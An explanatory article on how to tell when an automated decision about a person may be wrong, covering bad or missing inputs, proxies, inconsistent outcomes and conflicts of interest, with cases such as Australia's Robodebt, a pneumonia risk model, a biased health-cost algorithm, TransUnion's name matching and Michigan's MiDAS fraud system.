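# Signs that an automated decision may be wrong: bad inputs, unexplained inconsistency and conflicts of interest

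## Three grounds for suspecting an error

An automated decision is a decision about a person made entirely or mostly by a computer program. Banks use such programs to grant or refuse credit, welfare agencies to set benefits, insurers to approve treatment, and courts to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The programs handle far more cases than anyone could check by hand, so people looking for mistakes need a way to choose which decisions to examine.

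A woman applies to her bank for a loan and is refused because a program's estimate of how likely she is to repay falls below the bank's cut-off. She thinks the refusal is a mistake. But the bank turns down many people, nearly all of whom wanted a different answer, so her disappointment isn't evidence of an error. What would she have to point to before the bank ought to explain its decision?

### Kinds of program, kinds of error

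The program behind her letter could be a short list of fixed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the notices that US lenders must send, mentions several such rules: automatic denial for a declared bankruptcy, for a bad history with the same lender, or because the applicant is a minor. The developer of a machine-learning model instead runs a learning procedure over the records of past borrowers, and the procedure, rather than a person, selects the combination of facts that best predicted repayment. More recently, an operator (the agency or company that uses the system) can also have a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, draft a written recommendation from the file.

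A clerk at the bank may sign the result. The signature changes nothing if the clerk signs whatever is on the screen, but if the clerk weighs the recommendation, the refusal becomes harder to examine. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the applicant then has to learn both whether the program's output was sound and how the clerk used it, since a person can misuse a good recommendation or correct for a bad one.

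The refusal may be a mistake in three senses. It may be wrong on the facts, because she would have repaid. It may be wrong under the governing rule, for example if the bank counted her race against her, which is unlawful however well race predicts repayment. Or the bank may have used an improper process, such as losing her file and drawing lots, which would be improper even if she would have defaulted.

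*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses symbols to draw a further distinction within errors of fact. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A bank that wants to lend to exactly the people who repay would like its decision to equal y, but it cannot see y. Instead, it uses a set of recorded facts x and the probability p(x) that someone with those facts repays. It picks a threshold τ and lends when p(x) > τ. The bank's actual decision is another step removed from y, because the bank has only an estimate of p and its record of x may contain mistakes.

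Suppose the bank lends only to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 90 per cent, and 85 in 100 people with this woman's record repay. Refusing her correctly applies the bank's policy to the evidence, but 85 in 100 such refusals turn away someone who would have repaid. Nobody can observe the outcome, y, on the day of the decision. Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about a program that predicts whether a student will graduate within four years, since the outcome does not exist yet when the program runs. If the bank refuses the loan, the outcome will never exist, because a loan that was never made can be neither repaid nor defaulted on.

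Arguments about automated decisions are mostly about signals, which are observable facts that make an error more likely without proving one. Huang and Grote separate two standards of evidence: a triggering standard, met when there is enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to justify a review, and an overturn standard, met when there is enough to reverse the decision.

Suppose someone probes the bank's model with LIME, a tool that fits a straight-line approximation to a model's behaviour around one case, and finds that asking for a bigger loan would have raised this woman's chances. This suggests a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if she is right that a bigger loan should not raise her chances, and the approximation fits closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some similar applicant, though not necessarily for her. Most models are wrong for some applicants.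 Her intuition may also be wrong. For example, a higher income usually makes a borrower safer, but very high incomes can go with irregular self-employment. The finding is therefore a fair reason to review her file, but not a good enough reason to approve the loan.

### When a decision-maker owes an explanation

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard, examines which signals should oblige someone to explain a decision, based on what society already expects of human decision-makers. It defines an explanation as an account a person can follow of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a conclusion. The explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result,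 or why two similar-looking cases came out differently. A person can investigate these questions without reading the program's code, for example by changing one entry in the application, running it again and comparing the results.

On their account, a decision-maker owes an explanation when three conditions are all met. First, the decision has to affect somebody else. An investor may have to justify her strategy if she loses a client's money, but not if she loses only her own. Second, knowing about an error has to be useful, either for putting things right or for deciding better next time. A casino has no use for a winning roulette player's reasons, because it has no claim on the winnings and the situation will not recur. Third, there has to be some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur.

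The refused loan meets the first two conditions because the refusal affects the applicant and the bank can still lend if it finds a mistake. The remaining condition is a reason to suspect a mistake, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues say can come from the inputs, the outcomes or the integrity of the system.

Inputs are the information a decision-maker receives about a case. A surgeon who puts off an important operation because of the phase of the moon is using an irrelevant input. Some inputs are relevant but forbidden, such as race in decisions about housing or jobs. A lender may instead hold a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the forbidden input, as a postcode can for race in a segregated city. On the 2017 account, mere access to such information adds to suspicion, even before anyone has shown that the lender used it. An input can also be missing. If a lender refuses a loan without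 checking the applicant's credit report, the applicant has grounds to think the lender decided on incomplete information.

Outcomes can look wrong even to someone who knows nothing about the inputs. When the same decision-maker treats two apparently identical loan applicants differently, the difference may come from chance or from something unrelated to the loan. It is also suspicious when two markedly different applicants get the same answer, because the decision-maker may have missed an important fact. Sometimes an onlooker can reasonably infer a fault from a single outcome, such as a self-driving car veering off an empty road.

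In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the litigation that followed, her credit score was good. The refusal made no sense on its face, though it might still have been correct for some reason the score did not capture.

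The circumstances of a decision can give reason to doubt its integrity even when the inputs and the outcome both look proper. Company directors make important decisions and can be tempted to favour themselves at the shareholders' expense, so society may want boards to explain their decisions publicly and in advance. A loan program gains nothing from refusing an applicant, but the bank that operates it or the vendor that built it might. Dwork and Minow warn more generally that a system designed solely at the direction of a company or a government may serve only the interests of that company or government.

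An odd input shows an investigator where to look. An odd outcome suggests that something went wrong, but often doesn't show what. A conflict of interest does neither, because it is present in every decision the system makes, including the correct ones. It is a reason to monitor the system, but by itself only a weak reason to think that a particular applicant got the wrong answer.

### The price of explaining everything

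Doshi-Velez and colleagues would require an explanation only when there is reason to suspect an error, because explanations have drawbacks. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Medicine therefore asks newly graduated doctors to explain their decisions to senior ones, but lets experienced doctors work without doing so. Explanations can also mislead, since people are bad at reporting why they did things, and having to give one can change the decision, for better or worse.

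Much of the expense of explaining software's decisions comes early. A person can usually give reasons afterwards, but a program that stores nothing about its decisions cannot, so the developer has to build in that capacity from the start. This is a greater burden for small companies. It may also push a developer towards a model that is easier to explain but makes more errors. The paper's example of an absurd requirement is a smart toaster that has to explain its decision that the bread is ready.

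This argument has lost some force since 2017. Researchers now often use counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher", and Huang and Grote note that a single one takes little computation and needs no access to the model's internal workings. Using them to catch errors takes more computation, though. A job applicant may have been refused an interview that a white man would have got, even though changing only the applicant's race or only their gender would not have changed the decision. To rule out discrimination, one has to test every combination of the suspect characteristics. If each characteristic has one alternative value, two characteristics make three combinations and ten make 1,023. An operator that sends out only a few counterfactuals can choose the ones that suit it.

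Each ground comes in degrees, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that none of them is decisive. Weaker evidence is enough when the injury is serious and plainly redressable, and even a small harm can justify demanding an explanation when the evidence is strong. A family about to lose a house over a refused mortgage might be entitled to an explanation because one document was missing from the file. Someone refused a small overdraft would need stronger evidence, such as an identical applicant who was approved. Courts have a formal version of this threshold in the burden of production, the duty to offer some evidence before the other side has to respond. The paper gives no formula for weighing harm against evidence, and working out how much a given signal should raise suspicion of an error requires numbers.

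### Applicants who cannot see inside

An applicant is poorly placed to show any of these three grounds. She knows what she typed into the form, but not what the bank took from its own databases or from public records, where an entry may belong to a stranger with the same name (an example from Freiesleben and colleagues). She has seen only her own outcome, and she has never seen the bank's contract with its vendor. Huang and Grote observe that in a dispute over an individual decision, the affected person has to detect the error, while the institution may have an incentive to mask it. Dwork and Minow begin with people who never learn that a score exists and so cannot appeal it. A rule that applies only when someone suspects an error helps people who can see the errors made about them, and there is no particular reason to think that these people suffer most of the errors.

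If that is right, everyone should get some explanation without first having to give grounds for suspicion. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data-protection law, treats a right to an explanation as a prerequisite for contesting an automated decision. The survey of American law by Doshi-Velez and colleagues includes a precedent. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can detect an error. The explanation comes before the suspicion, which fits poorly with a theory that requires suspicion first.

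Credit law already works partly in this way. Under the rules covered by the CFPB's commentary, a consumer who is refused credit can get the lender's principal reasons without showing that anything went wrong. These reasons can be brief, so a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But it must name the factors that actually counted, even if their link to creditworthiness is unclear, as in the commentary's example of "age of automobile". An applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because of her car's age has the kind of sign of a possible error that the 2017 account requires. The brief reasons available to everyone can therefore give some people grounds to demand a fuller explanation.

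European law requires more explanation at the outset. In the Austrian phone customer's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the credit agency must describe the procedure it applied so that she could understand which of her data it had used, and how. Sending her only the algorithm would not be enough. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the ruling, mentions no requirement that she first show a reason to suspect an error. With €10 a month at stake, the harm can hardly have been serious enough to justify an explanation without such a reason.

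Reasons may be of little use to an applicant who cannot test them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a borrower who learns that her credit history was insufficient but cannot check that assessment or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart, an independent researcher, reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, the challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because eleven cases are very few, another 17 without access were still running, and Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly lie behind the association. The coding, all done by one person, also exaggerates the contrast. A borderline case counted as having access if the challengers could state a specific, testable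 claim about the system, so some of the stronger cases will have been put in that group for that reason alone.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly address the problem that applicants cannot see inside a system. They point out that explanation is only one way to hold the system to account, and that statistical evidence about the system as a whole is another. Without explaining a single decision, an auditor can compare a lender's approval rates for men and women while holding other factors equal, or compare the safety incidents of an automatic landing system with those of human pilots. Some errors show up only in these overall figures, so no applicant could spot them from her own letter. Huang and Grote assign the task of showing that a model is reliable to its developers and operators, who are better placed than applicants to gather such evidence.

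The remaining tool is a guarantee, a mathematical proof that a system has some property. People trust encryption on this basis. A lottery is fair because it follows a fixed procedure, even though nobody can fully explain why a particular number came up. But a proof needs a problem that someone can state completely in advance, and nobody can do that for lending. A bank could perhaps prove that its program puts every application through the same steps, but not that a particular applicant would have defaulted.

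Statistics cannot settle her case either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues concede that figures about overall performance cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. If 95 per cent of a bank's refusals were correct, she would still not know whether hers was among the other 5 per cent. The bank would also find it hard to calculate that figure, because it learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest monitoring systems whose decisions cannot be explained, to make sure that errors do not fall on protected groups. They do not say who should do the monitoring, or what would make a bank begin before anybody has complained.

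## Inputs that are missing or irrelevant

An investigator can often check a system's inputs without seeing the program or having a second decision to compare with the first. She does need a causal understanding of the decision, meaning what people know about which facts cause the outcome or which facts ought to govern it. She lists the facts that should settle the case and the inputs the system receives, then looks for facts that should count but never reach the system, and for inputs with no evident bearing on the outcome.

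A benefits statute may list, line by line, the facts that should count in a decision. In medicine, the list comes from physiology and clinical trials, and doctors know it is incomplete. A mismatch between the list and the system's inputs is therefore stronger evidence of error in a benefits case than in a medical one.

An input can be true and still hide the fact that matters. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes how an American state assessed whether ill people qualified for a carer. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. Automation of this kind limits the evidence to fields that someone thought of in advance, so there may be no field for a fact that would immediately change an official's mind.

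### Causes, proxies and coincidences

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will develop kidney failure, and four items in its old records turn out to help. In this diagram an arrow means "brings about":

- diabetes → kidney failure
- diabetes → insulin prescription
- diabetes → insulin treatment → normal blood-sugar reading
- appointment on a Tuesday (no arrows)

Diabetes is a cause because it damages the kidneys. An insulin prescription is a proxy for diabetes. It doesn't harm the kidneys, and it will miss diabetics who have never seen a doctor. A normal blood-sugar reading in a diabetic is a consequence of earlier treatment. It is reassuring as long as she keeps taking insulin, but if a program treated the reading as a sign that she could stop, she would lose the treatment that keeps her blood sugar normal. The Tuesday appointments are a coincidental correlate, because last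 year's Tuesday patients happened to be sicker and next year's probably won't be.

All four items can improve a model's score on the hospital's old records, so the hospital can't tell from a good score which kind it has.

An item's place in the diagram also depends on the decision. A postcode is close to a cause in flood insurance, because rivers flood particular places, but it can be a proxy for race in lending. When an item has both a proper and an improper use, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest changing it and comparing the effect on the decision with the effect expected from the proper use.

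### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, relied on the wrong kind of income data. Centrelink, the government's benefits service, pays people every fortnight, and the amount they are due depends on what they earned in each fortnight, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). The tax office could supply only the total that an employer had paid over a year or part of a year. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the department that ran Centrelink spread these totals evenly over the period of employment and treated the average as the person's real income.

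A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then nothing for the next 13 while on benefits. She truthfully reports no income for the benefit period, but her employer's tax record shows A$26,000, with employment dates that cover the whole year.

The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in a test case, describes the process the department used from 2017. For a woman who earned A$26,000 in half the year and nothing in the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits, a screening step multiplied the year's income by the share of the year spent on benefits (A$26,000 × 13/26 = A$13,000). She had reported no income while on benefits, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000. If she did not respond to a letter, an official spread the A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, which assigned her A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 when she had earned nothing.

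The department would have claimed only the benefit she would have lost on that income, not the full A$13,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit was A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$400, so her false debt over 13 fortnights would be A$5,200.

Averaging can also understate income. If she had secretly earned A$2,000 a fortnight while on benefits and nothing for the rest of the year, averaging would have counted only half of her hidden income. The scheme dealt with people who were unlikely to earn the same amount every fortnight. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), an expert who reported to the later public inquiry explained that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

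Deanna Amato, who brought the test case, was one of those students. She worked for the same café throughout the 2011–12 tax year but began full-time study in February 2012 and received a student benefit from April to June. The department divided her yearly pay of A$24,811 by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05 a fortnight. Her lawyers, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), wrote in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that this was almost four times what she had earned in those fortnights. The department claimed A$2,924.28 plus a penalty of A$291.10, wrote to an address she had left years before, and took her tax refund of A$1,709.87.

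When she found out and telephoned, an official checked the debt. The official noticed that the calculation began a fortnight before her payments did and cut the claim to A$2,504.42, but didn't change the averaging. The department asked her employer and her bank for records only after she sued, and both replied within two weeks. The records showed that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$482.83 and A$3.81 in two others.

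The department could have had the right input, because Amato had reported her fortnightly income at the time. But its instructions barred officials from relying on such reports unless they could verify them in conversation with the person. Browne and Brumby-Rendell describe how, before Robodebt, Centrelink would contact the employer or bank itself when someone did not answer. Under the new scheme, the accused person had to find payslips that could be years old.

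On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared the demand on Amato invalid. The attached reasons closely resemble the two-list comparison. The debt rested on an assumption that she had earned equal amounts each fortnight, but the official had no evidence for that assumption and her own reports contradicted it. The conclusion that she owed the money was therefore irrational in law. The government had already conceded the case and the two sides supplied the reasons jointly, so the reasons carry less authority than a judgment after argument. Still, the government had good reason not to concede the point lightly, because it faced claims from hundreds of thousands of other people.

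The bad input made every debt that rested on averaging alone unlawful, but it did not show that each person owed nothing. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a judgment in the later class action, lists a category of people whose debts equalled or exceeded what the government had taken, once officials recalculated them properly. The original demands sent to these people were wrong under the governing rule, and perhaps wrong in amount, but they did owe money. Others owed nothing, like Madeleine Masterton, an earlier challenger, whose debt fell from A$3,725.04 to A$602.87 and then to zero.

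The fault could be identified without data on outcomes. The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 found that government lawyers had pointed out in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law required actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser also warned that debts based on averaged income might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commissioner's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

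Documents that the Commission uncovered led to the reopening of a 2021 settlement of about A$112 million. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. He put the unlawful debts asserted against about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.763 billion, and the amount recovered from them at about A$751 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some 125,000 people have registered to claim and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

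### Asthma and pneumonia

Robodebt's officials could look up the right input in a statute, but doctors who build a model to predict deaths have no such text. A well-known example of what can go wrong is an American project from the 1990s that tried to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of the researchers' programs learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

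The pattern in the records was real. Doctors explained that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model had data on asthma and survival but no input for intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their death rate.

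Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, studied the problem again using records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. Their model adds up a separate risk score for each of 46 inputs and for some pairs of inputs, so a doctor can read every score as a graph. In this model, asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did a history of chest pain or heart disease. The model was also accurate, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846 for a random forest, a standard method whose workings are much harder to follow. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

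Each score is separate, so a doctor can delete the one for asthma. That stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but it doesn't show how dangerous pneumonia would be for an asthmatic patient without intensive care. Nobody can estimate that danger from the records if almost all such patients received the care. The explanation that intensive care is why asthmatic patients did well came from doctors' knowledge rather than an experiment, and these patients may also do well because they notice breathing trouble early.

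Later work suggests that the problem is common. Lengerich, Caruana, Nunnally and colleagues (2022), in *Death by Round Numbers*, applied similar models to hospital records and found that the risk of death changed abruptly at round values of laboratory tests. These changes come from doctors using round numbers to decide whom to treat, rather than from biology. As a result, a test result just past such a value can look safer than a slightly healthier one.

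### Health spending and health need

Unlike the asthma model, which predicted the right thing from incomplete information, the system examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) predicted the wrong thing. American hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Nobody had recorded need as a number, so the developer trained the system to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.

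Medical spending depends on both illness and access to care. Patients who struggle to reach a doctor, or who get less treatment when they do, cost less than equally sick patients who are treated fully. Spending is therefore a less reliable proxy for need among people with worse access.

The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. They compared the number of active chronic illnesses in Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatically identifying patients for the extra help, Black patients had 4.8 such illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to pass the threshold, the Black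 share of those above it would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The developer had left race out of the inputs, and the system predicted cost about equally well for both groups. An auditor who checked only how well it predicted cost, the outcome its developer had trained it to predict, would have passed it. The list of a system's inputs therefore has to include the outcome its developer chose for training, as well as the entries in each patient's file.

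The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias, so it was not limited to one hospital. The developer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess of untreated need among Black patients, measured in chronic illnesses at a given score, by 84 per cent. In their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan, Stern and colleagues (2021) reported the same kind of fault in other health care tools, and advised organisations to write down what they ideally want to predict before looking at what the tool predicts.

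### Relevant and irrelevant considerations in law

Courts that review government decisions have long made a similar comparison. In the United States, the leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road-safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then cancelled the requirement in 1981. It no longer expected much benefit because carmakers planned to fit almost all their cars with automatic belts that passengers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held the cancellation arbitrary, and all nine justices agreed that one reason was the agency's failure to consider simply requiring airbags. Under the Court's test, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider or entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem.

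English judges apply much the same idea. In the 1947 *Wednesbury* case, about a council that barred children from Sunday cinema, Lord Greene said that a public body must consider the matters the law requires it to consider and ignore irrelevant ones. He gave the example of a teacher dismissed for having red hair. Judges have since recognised a large third category of matters, which an official may consider but need not.

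In both countries, the statute and its purpose determine which factors are relevant, and these can differ from the factors that predict the outcome. For example, a person's need may entitle her to help even if it doesn't predict whether the help will work.

It is less clear how the English doctrine applies to a machine-learning model. In *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), Lord Hoffmann said that a planning authority must have regard to every material consideration but may give it no weight. An official who reads a medical letter and decides that it changes nothing has satisfied that test. A model may receive the same letter as a coded entry and assign it a weight of zero because such letters were rare in the training records. Nobody has judged whether this letter matters, so a claimant could reasonably argue that nobody has considered it.

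A legal challenge to an automated system can succeed on narrow grounds. Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, is calculated monthly, and its software counts wages in the month when they arrive. When a weekend or bank holiday moved their payday, some people paid near the end of the month received two wage payments in one assessment period and none in another, so their benefit rose and fell although their jobs had not changed. In *Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the minister's failure to correct this was irrational. The ruling addressed only this timing problem and left the monthly system in place.

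The doctrine has further limits. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that American courts usually presume an agency's individual decisions correct until someone offers evidence against them. English courts must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the fault. The doctrine also applies only to public bodies. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, drawing on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, points out that private companies are often free to decide for poor reasons or no reason. An applicant turned down by a company generally needs a more specific law, such as one against discrimination, to challenge the decision.

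### Does a prediction need a causal story?

There is a serious objection to judging inputs this way. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2015) points out that deciding whether to pay for a rain dance requires knowing what causes rain, while deciding whether to carry an umbrella only requires knowing whether it will rain. If a lender's decision is like the one about the umbrella, an input that improves the forecast is worth using, however odd it looks.

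Odd inputs can improve forecasts. Berg, Burg, Gombović and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 purchases on credit from a German online furniture shop. They used traces that every customer leaves, such as the type of phone or computer, the email provider and the time of day, to predict who would fail to pay. These traces alone gave an AUC of 69.6 per cent, slightly better than the 68.3 per cent for a conventional credit score. Combining the two gave 73.6 per cent.

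Intuitions about causes can also be badly wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A panel asked in 1970 to list the relevant facts would probably have left out bacterial infection, which researchers identified in the 1980s as a major cause. If a model had used a sign of infection, the panel might have dismissed it as irrelevant.

When a decision affects the outcome being predicted, a forecast based on how people fared under past decisions can fail as soon as anyone acts on it. For example, sending an asthmatic patient home changes her chance of dying. A rain forecast doesn't have this problem, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

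Conditions can also change without the decision-maker doing anything. Google Flu Trends estimated the level of flu in the United States from what people typed into the search engine. Its developers had removed searches about high-school basketball, which rise and fall with flu only because both have a winter season. Even so, *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy, King and colleagues, 2014) found that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The paper suggested that changes to the search engine were partly responsible. People who know about a rule can also adapt to it. If a shop refuses credit to customers with a certain email provider, a customer who doesn't intend to pay can switch to another provider in a few minutes, but a record of paying off old debts is harder to fake.

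Finally, some decisions need a legally valid reason, and a correlation may not be one. A benefits agency can't cut someone's payment because people with similar phones tend to under-report their income, even if that correlation is real.

This reply doesn't justify banning every input that lacks an explanation. Causal links can weaken too. Losing a job usually makes default more likely, but less so in a year when the government replaces lost wages. A developer can also retrain a model as conditions change. The law doesn't always require an obvious causal link either, as the American credit rules on "age of automobile" show. And the objection is mostly right for a forecast that alters nothing, as in the umbrella example.

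When an input seems odd, it is best to ask the operator for evidence that it still predicts the outcome in records made after the model was built, that it does so for each group of people affected, and that it would continue to do so once the decisions changed. An operator who has that evidence should usually be allowed to keep the input if the law permits it. But accuracy can't excuse leaving out an input that the governing rule requires. Averaging would have been unlawful even if most of the debts had been correct.

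### Why deleting a forbidden input leaves its proxies

Deleting race or another protected characteristic from the records does not always prevent bias, though developers who may not use it often treat deletion as sufficient. The health-spending system had no column for race, and its scores still favoured white patients. A small example shows how the remaining inputs can carry the same information.

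A hypothetical insurer has customers from two groups, A and B, in two equally large districts, North and South. Group A makes up 90 per cent of North and 10 per cent of South. In the insurer's records, 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B claim each year, whichever district they live in. A model given each customer's group predicts exactly those rates, and adding the district doesn't change its predictions.

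Now the insurer deletes the group and trains again. The best prediction for a district is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the people living there:

- North: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 per cent
- South: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 per cent

Before the deletion, the district had no effect on predicted risk, but now it makes a difference of eight points. The average predicted risk is 18.2 per cent for group A and 11.8 per cent for group B, so 6.4 points of the original 10-point gap between the groups remain. The few members of group B who live in North are worse off, since their predicted risk has risen from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

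The insurer could delete the district as well, but a real file has dozens of other entries, such as schools, shops and first names. A learning procedure can combine these weak clues into a strong one. Deleting everything connected with the group would also remove information with a legitimate use.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed including the forbidden characteristic when estimating the model, so that no other input takes over its effect. The model then ignores each person's group when making predictions. In the example, district would have no effect of its own, and the model would predict the overall average of 15 per cent for everyone. The insurer's forecasts would be less accurate, and its lawyers would have to be satisfied that using the characteristic during development was lawful.

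Deleting an input can also hurt the people the deletion is meant to protect. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied predictions of bowel cancer. Recorded family history predicted the disease less well for Black patients than for white ones, which the researchers attributed to less complete records. A model without race gave "no family history" the same weight for both groups, and so underestimated the risk for Black patients. The researchers could detect this only because their data still included race.

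## Inputs that cannot be trusted

Family history is relevant to predicting bowel cancer, but it misleads when a patient's file wrongly shows none. Checking whether a system uses the right kinds of information won't reveal this error, because the system does consider family history but the entry is false. An investigator has to trace the entry from when someone first recorded it to when the system used it.

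Suppose an agency wants to know whether a woman worked while she drew unemployment benefit. Her employer reports her wages, and the agency's software matches the report to a person in its files, converts it into the form the program needs, and compares the result with her claim. The employer may send an old or mistaken figure. The software may match the report to a stranger with the same name, drop a field during conversion, or turn a quarter's pay into an incorrect weekly wage. Someone with a stake in the result may also falsify the record before it arrives. The official who sees the final number cannot tell from the number alone whether it is correct.

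### Why most matches to a rare list are wrong

An operator checks one million applicants against a list that includes 100 of them. The check finds 95 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 people. Of the about 1,095 matches, 95 are correct, which is less than 9 per cent.

In general, let b be the share of applicants who are truly on the list, s the share of those people whom the match finds, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is really on the list is

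sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

With b = 0.0001, s = 0.95 and f = 0.001, this comes to 8.7 per cent. If 10,000 of the million applicants were on the list instead of 100, the same software would produce 9,500 correct matches and 990 wrong ones, so 91 per cent of its flags would be right. In both cases, the vendor could truthfully advertise that its software classifies 99.9 per cent of applicants correctly. A vendor's test results may supply s and f, but an official also needs b to know how far to trust a flag.

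Comparing a second fact, such as the date of birth, removes most of the strangers who share a name. It also loses some true matches, because clerks mistype dates. Operators can recover those by accepting near matches, but this lets some strangers back in. A match is therefore a reason to look further. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, cites a 1988 American statute that bars agencies from cutting off someone's benefits on the basis of a computer match until they have verified it and let the person respond.

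TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold a service that checked whether customers were among the few people on a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom it is generally unlawful to do business. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) describes how the software compared only first and last names.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. His credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on the list, and a salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company left the alert out of the copy it sent and disclosed it in a separate letter.

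He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them could seek damages over the alerts, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to outside businesses. The majority compared the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. Someone who finds a false record before the company shares it may therefore be unable to get damages in an American federal court, although the Court left room for an order to prevent imminent harm.

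TransUnion had called each person only a "potential match", which was literally true. The Court thought that being labelled a potential terrorist did much the same damage as being labelled a terrorist.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could compare records, find fraud and start collection without human involvement. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains that MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire when their claims didn't match the wages their employers had paid. If a claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the program found that she had intentionally misled the agency.

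A claimant who replied could still be found to have committed fraud, because certain multiple-choice answers produced that finding even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS had no programming for judging intent, so it could not distinguish lies from mistakes. The agency added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and if people didn't pay, it took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

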